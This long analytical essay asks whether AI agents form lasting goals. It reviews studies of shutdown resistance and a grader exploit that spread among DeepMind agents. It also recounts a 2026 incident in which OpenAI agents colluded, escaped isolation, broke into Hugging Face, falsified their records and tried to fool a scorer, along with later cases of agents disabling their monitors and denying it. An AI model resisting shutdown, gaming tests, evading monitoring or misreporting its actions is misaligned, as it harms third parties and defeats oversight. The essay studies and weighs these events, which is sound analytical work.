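If a capable agent goes wrong, it matters whether it goes wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half averages 10, with a variance of 9 and an error-incoherence of 1. Both have the same total error, but only the first consistently errs in the same direction.

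Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, SWE-bench issues and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, longer attempts were more scattered than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat more scattered errors on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

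The LessWrong writer RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper defines incoherence as variance's share of the error, which doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent by this definition and almost never wrong. RobertM also thinks that the results on model size lean toward the opposite conclusion and that the paper's case relied heavily on the word "incoherent". One of the researchers conceded in the comments that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

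The finding about length may also come partly from the questions. On many of them, a long chain of plausible reasoning can reach more of the possible answers than a short one can, so the answers would scatter more.

A narrower version of the "hot mess" result holds up well, and it fits what AutoGPT's failures suggested about small errors accumulating over a long run. It doesn't depend on agents having goals or habits. But every main task had a right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training had aimed at that answer. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could become the main source of error as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests looks like that kind of error. The result is therefore some evidence about how well agents stay on task, but very little about what they do when training has aimed them at something else.

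### Shutdown: self-preservation or finishing the job?

Other experiments test whether models resist being switched off, as Omohundro's chess robot would. In September 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown to finish a list of maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the study. Partway through the list, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Of 13 models, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

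The rates depended heavily on wording. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

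Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more ordinary explanation for the resistance to shutdown. Its researchers read the reasoning of their own Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's set-up and found that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main job. When they stated that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting. They also strengthened the instructions for three leading models in two ways. In one version, they explained that the models could comply by asking for the next problem. In the other, they said they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in both cases. The second result is hard to reconcile with a fear of death, since that message ought to have made a frightened system resist more.

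Palisade partly agreed. One of its researchers wrote that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general motive to survive. But the researcher did not think this explanation was enough, because nobody understood how training had produced the drive. Others in the discussion thought that DeepMind had overstated the ambiguity. They argued that a person told to take a quiz, and to let anyone who wants their pen take it, would not normally hide the pen.

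The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested. The chess robot has no fear of death either, and protects itself only because it has games to win. Palisade found the same pattern with maths problems in place of chess. The important difference is that the models' goal came from the prompt and presumably ended with the list of problems, while the robot's goal lasts. Such narrow resistance is compatible with a general tendency towards self-preservation but is little evidence for one.

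Thorstad is more sceptical still, arguing that this was a single study of a single harmless task, that the problem lay mostly with one model out of 13, and that the results for the other 12 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair about catastrophe, which is Thorstad's subject, but a little too generous to o3 and GPT-5, which needed an extra sentence in the prompt before they would stop.

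The way those two models interpreted their instructions explains nearly all of their behavior. But Grok 4 kept working in most runs even after a direct instruction to comply, and ambiguity does not explain that well. A learned habit of finishing tasks, which outcome training might reward, is a better explanation. Grok 4's behavior is a clear case of an agent pursuing an assigned goal against other instructions, in a setting that was artificial but not very elaborate.

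The assigned task explains less of a later result. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that the others existed. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up the pattern from human writing, in which people protect their families and sometimes strangers. Another possibility they raise is a general aversion to harming other agents. Either motive would come from training rather than from a wish to finish a job. The learned pattern seems the simpler explanation.

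### Cheating that spreads

Experiments on one agent at a time can miss habits that agents pick up from one another. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems, with an automatic grader and a shared library of notes. In the first 57 minutes they correctly solved 37. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the grader. The method of exploiting it spread through the library and later through messages between agents, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in under competitive pressure.

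The trick may have spread partly because most of the agents hadn't noticed the flaw until they read about it, which again makes it hard to separate ability from inclination. But the agents that hesitated presumably knew about the trick already, so something else must have changed their behaviour. They may have taken the accepted cheats as a sign of what the people in charge would allow, or copied other agents, much as newer models copied the drift in GPT-4o mini's portfolio. The speed of the spread doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

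The work was closer to real research than stacking blocks or trading imaginary shares, but none of these explanations requires the agents to have a goal of their own. Nobody had told them to cheat, but they were competing at their assigned job, which was to produce solutions the grader would accept. A test for something more lasting would start the same model afresh on a different task, without the library or cheating teammates, and check whether it cheated more than before. There is little reason to expect that it would cheat more, because the network would be unchanged without further training.

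## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and other incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software when cheating spread among the agents. Agents that were supposed to work alone found one another, spent days trying to fool the test's scorer, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for clues.

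On 26 August, OpenAI and three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, published separate reports, which run to 37 and 91 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The transcripts are much better evidence about goals than a benchmark score, because they often include an agent's stated reason for what it did next.

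### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. In each task, the agent has to use one particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Agents were told in the instructions that they would fail if they got the data any other way.

Many of the tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

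$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had often caught cheating in June. Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could work, and some budgets allowed several days.

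### From a request for ideas to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and asked any other agents for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also got past the isolation OpenAI had set up around them and, in about 7% of the transcripts, falsified parts of their own records.

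Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without carrying out the attack it called for. Submitting those answers would have earned them full marks on the first night. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any answer obtained without the attack. They spent the following days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not using. The mistake was reasonable, since the published version of ExploitGym does penalise such answers, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

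They organised large projects to do this. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July one of them found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some only briefly.

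That percentage comes from a selected group. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents joined the discussion, and most of those that did had gone looking for a way to cheat. The others may never have found the discussion, so the figure doesn't show how many agents would have joined if all had been invited.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but do not know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible.

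The agents' collective work was impressive but uneven. They divided up jobs and agreed on ways to pause or veto risky steps. One agent then announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody answered. Several agents crashed their own runs in failed experiments. By 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined.

### What the agents were after

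Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for new arrivals and tag every motive it found in their reasoning.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
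| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The average agent had 3.7 of these motives. The model chose understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully. The 100 agents were also not independent of one another, since nearly all of them ran on the same network and they had been reading the same messages.

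OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions. Some did, but the outside team's account fits the sequence of events better. The group could already produce correct answers, and many agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They lacked a way to make an answer look legitimate.

Nearly all these motives relate to the test, which supports the view that the agents were only trying to finish an assigned task. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials in general are more troubling, because Bostrom expected agents with almost any final goal to adopt this kind of instrumental goal. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. One of the main coordinators hoped to find logs of other agents' attempts at its own task, which might contain new ideas even if all those agents had failed. It added that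 it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem".

The 25 agents with assignments complicate the idea of an assigned goal. They were carrying out a set task, as a bounded executor would, but another agent had set it. Wijk and colleagues think that agents may have taken messages like these assignments as instructions. An agent that follows any plausible instruction can take part in an attack without having a goal of its own.

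### Successors and sacrifices

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 had asked for ideas, a new agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor directed hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the group's assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Other agents also passed on what they knew near the end of their runs.

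In OpenClaw and the AI Village, people had built the notes and repeated prompts that carried a goal from one run to the next. Here the agents set up the handover themselves, which is better evidence that an aim can last beyond a single run. But OpenAI had given both agents the same task, so the successor inherited only its predecessor's plan for completing the task and the belief that the way to do so was to fool the scorer.

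Some agents gave up their own chances of success for the group. Learning about the scorer sometimes required an agent to risk failing its task or end its run early. The successor told other agents to recruit volunteers, and the recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or had already seen the answer to their task. The group called agents that had seen the answer "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to disqualify them.

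The recruiters could be pushy. An agent called KAM1196A agreed to an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have gone ahead, although the investigators did not confirm this. A second agent worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, then decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

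How much concern for others does this require? Suppose an agent thinks it has a chance *q* of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of *n* other agents by *d* each. If it gives each of them a weight *w* compared with itself, the sacrifice is worth making when

$$w\,n\,d > q$$

For an agent with a 1% chance of passing, giving up that chance so that 300 others each gain one percentage point is worthwhile if *w* is greater than 1/300. A "poisoned" agent that thinks its chances are close to zero can therefore make the sacrifice while caring very little about anyone else. An agent that expected to pass would have given up much more. One such agent had invented one kind of experiment and prepared to try it at the end of its own run, but cancelled shortly before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

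The ordinary sharing is harder to explain by self-interest. Agents usually shared discoveries without any clear benefit to their own task and rarely asked for anything in return. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that pursued their own tasks and left the general work to others, but did not notice any. Some agents described their help as altruistic. Training is a likely source of this behaviour, because OpenAI had rewarded its models for working well in teams.

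### Few refusals, and no warning to a person

The agents generally understood that attacking Hugging Face was not part of the test. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that the task was impossible, and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined to take part, because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

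In a third case, an agent asked the group for consent to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. An agent called 38148c vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access, and the first agent obeyed. Earlier, 38148c had itself found the way into Hugging Face's servers that the agents recruited that morning went on to use. Scruples from training therefore had some effect on how agents behaved during the attack, but very little on whether they joined it.

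Joining the attack may also have been less of a decision than it seems. In the portfolio experiments, newer models had often continued an older model's drift when they took over its run. An agent that arrived on 11 July found a record full of other capable agents attacking Hugging Face, and joining them was the natural way to continue it.

No agent tried to warn a person, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one, and some reported their concerns to the other agents instead. Their silence is less sinister than it sounds, because the test included no user for them to write to. But they had found ways around much harder obstacles when they thought their scores depended on it.

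The agents also put far more effort into deceiving software than into deceiving people. In the transcripts, they often reason about how to get past automated checks, including security checks at both companies, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. The focus on software fits an aim centred on the score, since the agents believed that a machine would award it.

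### Habits from training

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But its own account of how the models were trained makes the behaviour look less accidental.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and again received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model.

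The cooperation had begun earlier. On 12 May an agent in training could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which agents used an official tool to work together. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those passing data to agents that were not supposed to have it, became much more frequent.

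So outcome training had rewarded several of the habits that agents later combined in the attack. An agent could learn to search for another route when the permitted one is blocked, and do so on any task, without having a goal that persists between tasks. Longer runs gave agents more time to search, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the discussion.

The prompt also mattered a great deal. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. If a different prompt can nearly remove a disposition, it looks more like one of Christiano's redirectable wants than a fixed purpose. But the model may have wanted a good score in both cases and been more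 careful about the rules with the product setup.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI agreed to let the investigators answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week. They were not to examine the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions matter most for deciding whether a system has goals of its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for inquiries into the motives behind such incidents soon after OpenAI disclosed this one.

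The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits, it had only about 285 transcripts, covering a minority of the attack's activity. It made one of the most important findings, that agents had falsified their records, only on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team had already seen.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A full-time reader would need more than 30 years to get through 1,300 of them, even at one million tokens each. Wijk and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an act was malicious and deceptive. They noticed no outright lies, but were not confident that they would have caught them. They also could not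 run experiments on the main research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues write that their wish for companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

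Readers on LessWrong were grateful for the report but criticized these terms. One commenter said the team was far too small and its questions far too narrow, and asked why nobody independent was investigating the takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that a report is not independent if the company can redact it and decline to invite its authors back. This commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

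### A lasting goal, or a very long attempt to pass a test?

These agents provide a stronger case for lasting goals than any of the earlier examples. They worked for days and changed methods when one failed. Their projects continued after the agents that started them were gone. Hundreds of agents with different tasks converged on the same aim and pursued it even though they knew their instructions forbade it. They wanted the scorer to accept their work, in Soares's behaviourist sense of wanting.

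The alternative is that the agents were carrying out an assigned task without much restraint. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. A reader on LessWrong similarly described the agents as reasoning backwards from the rather dull goal of passing.

Supporters of this second view can point to what happened when the attack stopped being useful. PHASEONE10841's successor hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its test, and sent other agents to look for a link. They found none, and the successor seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have finished or run out of budget. Activity across the group also declined on 12 July, by which time the search had produced little that would help trick the scorer. The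 sudden end of so many runs is enough to explain much of that decline. Some agents still running on 13 July went back to attacking OpenAI's own systems, which suggests that they had given up on Hugging Face but not on their aim.

A loss of interest doesn't distinguish the two views well, because Omohundro's chess robot would also abandon a plan that no longer helped it win. The agents' willingness to end their own runs is just as ambiguous, since an agent that believes it has already lost no longer needs to survive in order to win. These agents showed little sign of valuing survival for its own sake, but the arguments about instrumental goals don't depend on their doing so. The evidence on this point is also thin. One of the investigators said in the LessWrong discussion that the team had not looked into what agents did at the ends of their runs.

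The agents' instructions are a better way to tell the two apart. OpenAI had told them to attack a program through a specified flaw. An agent intent on following those instructions would have reported that the task was impossible, and one aiming only for the right answer could have stopped on the first night. The agents instead kept trying to get an imagined scorer to approve something they knew it ought to reject. Nobody had assigned them this aim, though it came from the test in the sense that the test had a score.

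The training record shows similar behaviour on tasks about spreadsheets, software and social media, so it did not depend on ExploitGym alone. The models may have acquired a general desire for their work to be accepted, which Christiano thought training on reward might cause, or they may have a set of habits that any blocked task can set off. The two explanations predict different behaviour where nothing is scored, but this incident took place entirely inside a test, so it does not show which is right.

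### Other incidents disclosed by October

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident that OpenAI had not made public (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI published six incidents under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one of them, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". An agent might delete such a line merely because it got in the way of a job, even if the deletion looks like a bid for independence.

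OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but had taken months to discover and disclose them. The four brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

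Neither number measures how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI's agents carry out an enormous number of runs and the published cases are only the ones somebody noticed. Both numbers still make it harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as an isolated event.

The two most interesting incidents for the question of goals came a few days later. In both, agents doing assigned work took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that OpenAI used to monitor them. One of the agents then denied having done it. Rao's *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (2026) treats the incidents as evidence that even the safeguards around AI systems are vulnerable to AI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said that "benign" over-persistence might explain both incidents, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

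Over-persistence means continuing with a task after the user would want the agent to stop. It could easily lead an agent to weaken a monitor that was blocking its work, much as some models ignored a shutdown notice to keep working on the maths problems. Over-persistence explains the denial less well, because lying about the monitor afterwards would not help finish the job. The denial may not have been a deliberate lie, since language models have given false accounts of their own actions ever since AutoGPT claimed to have tested a tutorial on nonexistent users, but an agent trying to avoid correction would have made the same denial.

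## What each side concluded by the end of 2026

The agent's denial that it had weakened its monitor could have been deceit or a muddled account of its own work. Much of the evidence from 2026 was similarly ambiguous, and it changed the views of the main writers on the subject less than one might expect. Steven Byrnes still thought the dangerous systems would be a different kind of AI. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the year's events as steps towards the disaster they had warned about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor still expected people and organisations to set the pace of change.

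### Byrnes: the wrong kind of algorithm

Byrnes (2025) sets out the most developed version of the detour view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He thinks language models will never reach it, however companies extend them with scaffolds or reinforcement learning.

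Byrnes bases his argument on the brain. The human cortex seems to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its surface, and the plan for building a brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. Humans used the same brain design to survive on the African savannah and later to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and that nobody has found it yet. He thinks AI companies make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

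Unlike other forecasters, Byrnes thinks robots will be able to take on new kinds of work without new research for each one. Economists expect people to do that research, and most AI safety researchers expect AIs to do it eventually. A person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and Byrnes expects an AI with the right algorithm to do the same.

Byrnes guesses that such an AI could train on a single gaming graphics card. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, compared with the millions assumed in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Sixty researchers could do 30 person-years of work in six months if the work could be split cleanly among them. In Bostrom's formula for the speed of a takeoff, *R*, the difficulty of improving the system, would be tiny. The takeoff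 would then be fast even if people supplied all the effort, so Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the AI improving itself.

The brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence about how many person-years it would take to get from a promising version to superintelligence. Byrnes offers his numbers as guesses.

Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, asked Byrnes about coding agents in February 2026. In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes says he hasn't installed one but believes the reports. When pressed, he supposes he would have been surprised by how much language models can do. He no longer says they will plateau, because chess engines haven't plateaued either and still only play chess. He now says language models struggle more the further a task gets from their training data.

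In the written discussion of the interview, Byrnes explains why he doubts that a model could fix this by learning from its own work. A model trained on a fair sample of its own output learns nothing, because it already predicts that output as well as possible. If the sampling favours likelier tokens, training on the output only makes those tokens likelier still. Someone or something therefore has to select the true results. Byrnes thinks a model that did this itself would let some mistakes through, train on them, and become more confidently wrong each time. Another commenter replied that agents could check their work against experiments or human reviewers. Outcome training already does something similar wherever software can test an answer, so Byrnes's argument is strongest in fields without such tests.

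Byrnes's view fits the finding that agents do well on checkable tasks but have weaker judgment. It also fits the obedience of most coding agents, since he never expected them to be the dangerous kind of AI. The July attack is harder to reconcile with his view. *Foom & Doom 1* compares today's AIs to people who need angels to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. In the attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents assigned one another tasks for days without such help, although they did it clumsily and never fooled the scorer.

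Byrnes said in advance that he would be proved wrong if an AI wrote a business plan, founded a company and grew it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. The test is clear but very demanding, and an AI might become dangerous well before passing it. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published on 4 December, he describes his main threat model as unchanged since 2019.

### Soares, Yudkowsky, Cotra and Mowshowitz: the expected agents

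In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount the rise of coding agents and then describe incidents in 2026 in which groups of agents coordinated to cheat, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated their own mortality. They also mention a similar incident at Anthropic in July, in which agents manipulated people.

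"Mortality" is a loaded word. An agent that tries to find out what will end its run may only be calculating how much time it has left for the task. But the post is right that the agents chose leaders and made sacrifices, which few people would have expected from a system that only executes instructions.

In a personal essay that August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately to steal answer keys. She was wrong about both the number and the motive. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Compared with that, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

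She expected that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Some readers mistook this for a prediction of a takeover within six months, and asked what weapons the agents would use. She thought the agents might first weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the operation. They could then gain control of the company's research as people handed more of it over to them. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

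Nobody has defined the scale on which the July attack was halfway. For this story to begin, agents would also need a motive that the July agents did not clearly have. The July agents wanted a scorer to accept their work, and an agent that wants only that has no reason to stay hidden in a company after its run has been scored. Cotra thought agents could acquire the motive if their cooperation, their deceptiveness and the time span of their aims increased again by as much as they had before, but that extrapolates from a single jump. One reader suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong name for a system that was trying very hard to finish its task and found concealment useful.

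Her worry about evidence is stronger. The agents falsified records to fool software, but people read the same records. A group that tried to fool people could leave far fewer traces, so the next incident might look milder than July's even if it was worse.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz called the attack "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. Many agents sought general knowledge and capabilities for the group, which he identified as instrumental convergence.

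Mowshowitz was also struck that the agents shared rather than leaving it to others. He compares them to agents following functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined the choices of everyone who reasons the same way. Nearly all the agents ran on the same network, so if one had decided to take help and give none, the others would probably have done the same. OpenAI had also rewarded its models for teamwork, which is a simpler explanation.

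Omohundro and Bostrom did predict that agents would seek access and resources. But "exactly" is too strong, because their arguments did not particularly suggest agents that would give up their own runs for strangers or worry more about a scoring program than about the people in charge.

People who expected dangerous agents have a good explanation for why so many agents with different tasks came to pursue the same forbidden aim. They have more trouble explaining how agents behave in ordinary work. The Claude instances that translated Bun pursued whatever goal their prompts gave them, and OpenAI could cut attacks outside the assigned task more than a hundredfold by changing the prompt and scaffold. Soares can answer that an agent may keep a want without showing it, but this makes his view harder to test.

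He had not set a clear test in 2023 either. Shapira, who shares much of his pessimism, did change his mind, though only slightly by his own account. He told Byrnes he had believed that even getting an AI to make coffee safely would be hard, because it would go on to optimise everything else. He was giving up that belief after using Claude Code, which works for a while and then waits for the next command, but he did not expect the obedience to last forever.

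### Narayanan and Kapoor: institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. They call AI "normal" but accept that its effects could be enormous. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers who had been won over by disappointment with GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood the thesis. The thesis was mainly about how fast people and organisations can change, so one disappointing model did little to support it.

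Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, concede more to their opponents than the word "normal" suggests. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the delays will come from other steps. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also want to find out how to make the trials faster.

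They see alignment as only one of many defences, and think society's resilience is the most neglected. Agents' goals matter less on this view than on the others, because a well-defended company is harder to break into whether the intruder is an agent pursuing its own aims or an obedient agent working for a criminal.

This view explains ordinary use well. People gave Claude Code short jobs although it could have managed longer ones, and agents did worse on OpenAI's internal work than on METR's tasks. The July attack partly supports the view, since Hugging Face locked the agents out a week before OpenAI found evidence that they were its own. But slow institutions did not hold the agents back much. Hundreds of them joined the attack in a few days, and OpenAI, which was running them, failed to keep up.

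The view is also weaker inside an AI company than outside one. A better training method may need only some computing time and the company's decision to use it, while a new drug has to pass through hospitals and regulators.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks, and they plan a test that could count against that view. They will repeatedly give agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research, and look for early warnings that AI can automate AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. If reviewers start accepting such papers, the gap between the two kinds of task will be narrowing.

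### Does a fast takeoff need an AI with its own goals?

Omohundro's chess robot improves itself because a better robot wins more games. Cotra's hidden agents are a modern version of the same idea, since they would shape the next models to suit themselves. Both scenarios require a goal that outlasts the assigned task and that the system will pursue even when people object. The July attack is the best evidence so far that such goals might form, and it took place within a few days of testing.

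A company can also start a takeoff deliberately, by setting as many agents as it can afford to work on building a better model. The company has the long-term goal and keeps assigning the work, much as OpenClaw's timer keeps an assistant going, so no agent needs a goal beyond its current experiment. If the agents are good enough, they speed up the development of better agents, and *O* in Bostrom's formula rises with the system's intelligence.

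Soares could object that research is the kind of long, obstacle-filled task that requires wanting. Research may well require wanting in his behaviourist sense, but a want that lasts only until the next prompt would be enough.

Unwanted goals might even slow this kind of takeoff, because a company whose agents exploited their grader, as in Google DeepMind's simulation, would be making less progress than it thought.

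As long as people assign the work, they can stop it. But a company that hands its research to agents gives them the access that Cotra's scenario requires, so a takeoff in which people assign the work could turn into the kind Cotra describes.

### What the November forecasts rest on

According to METR, research by agents that follow instructions is already speeding up work at at least one AI company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Summarising the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively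 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

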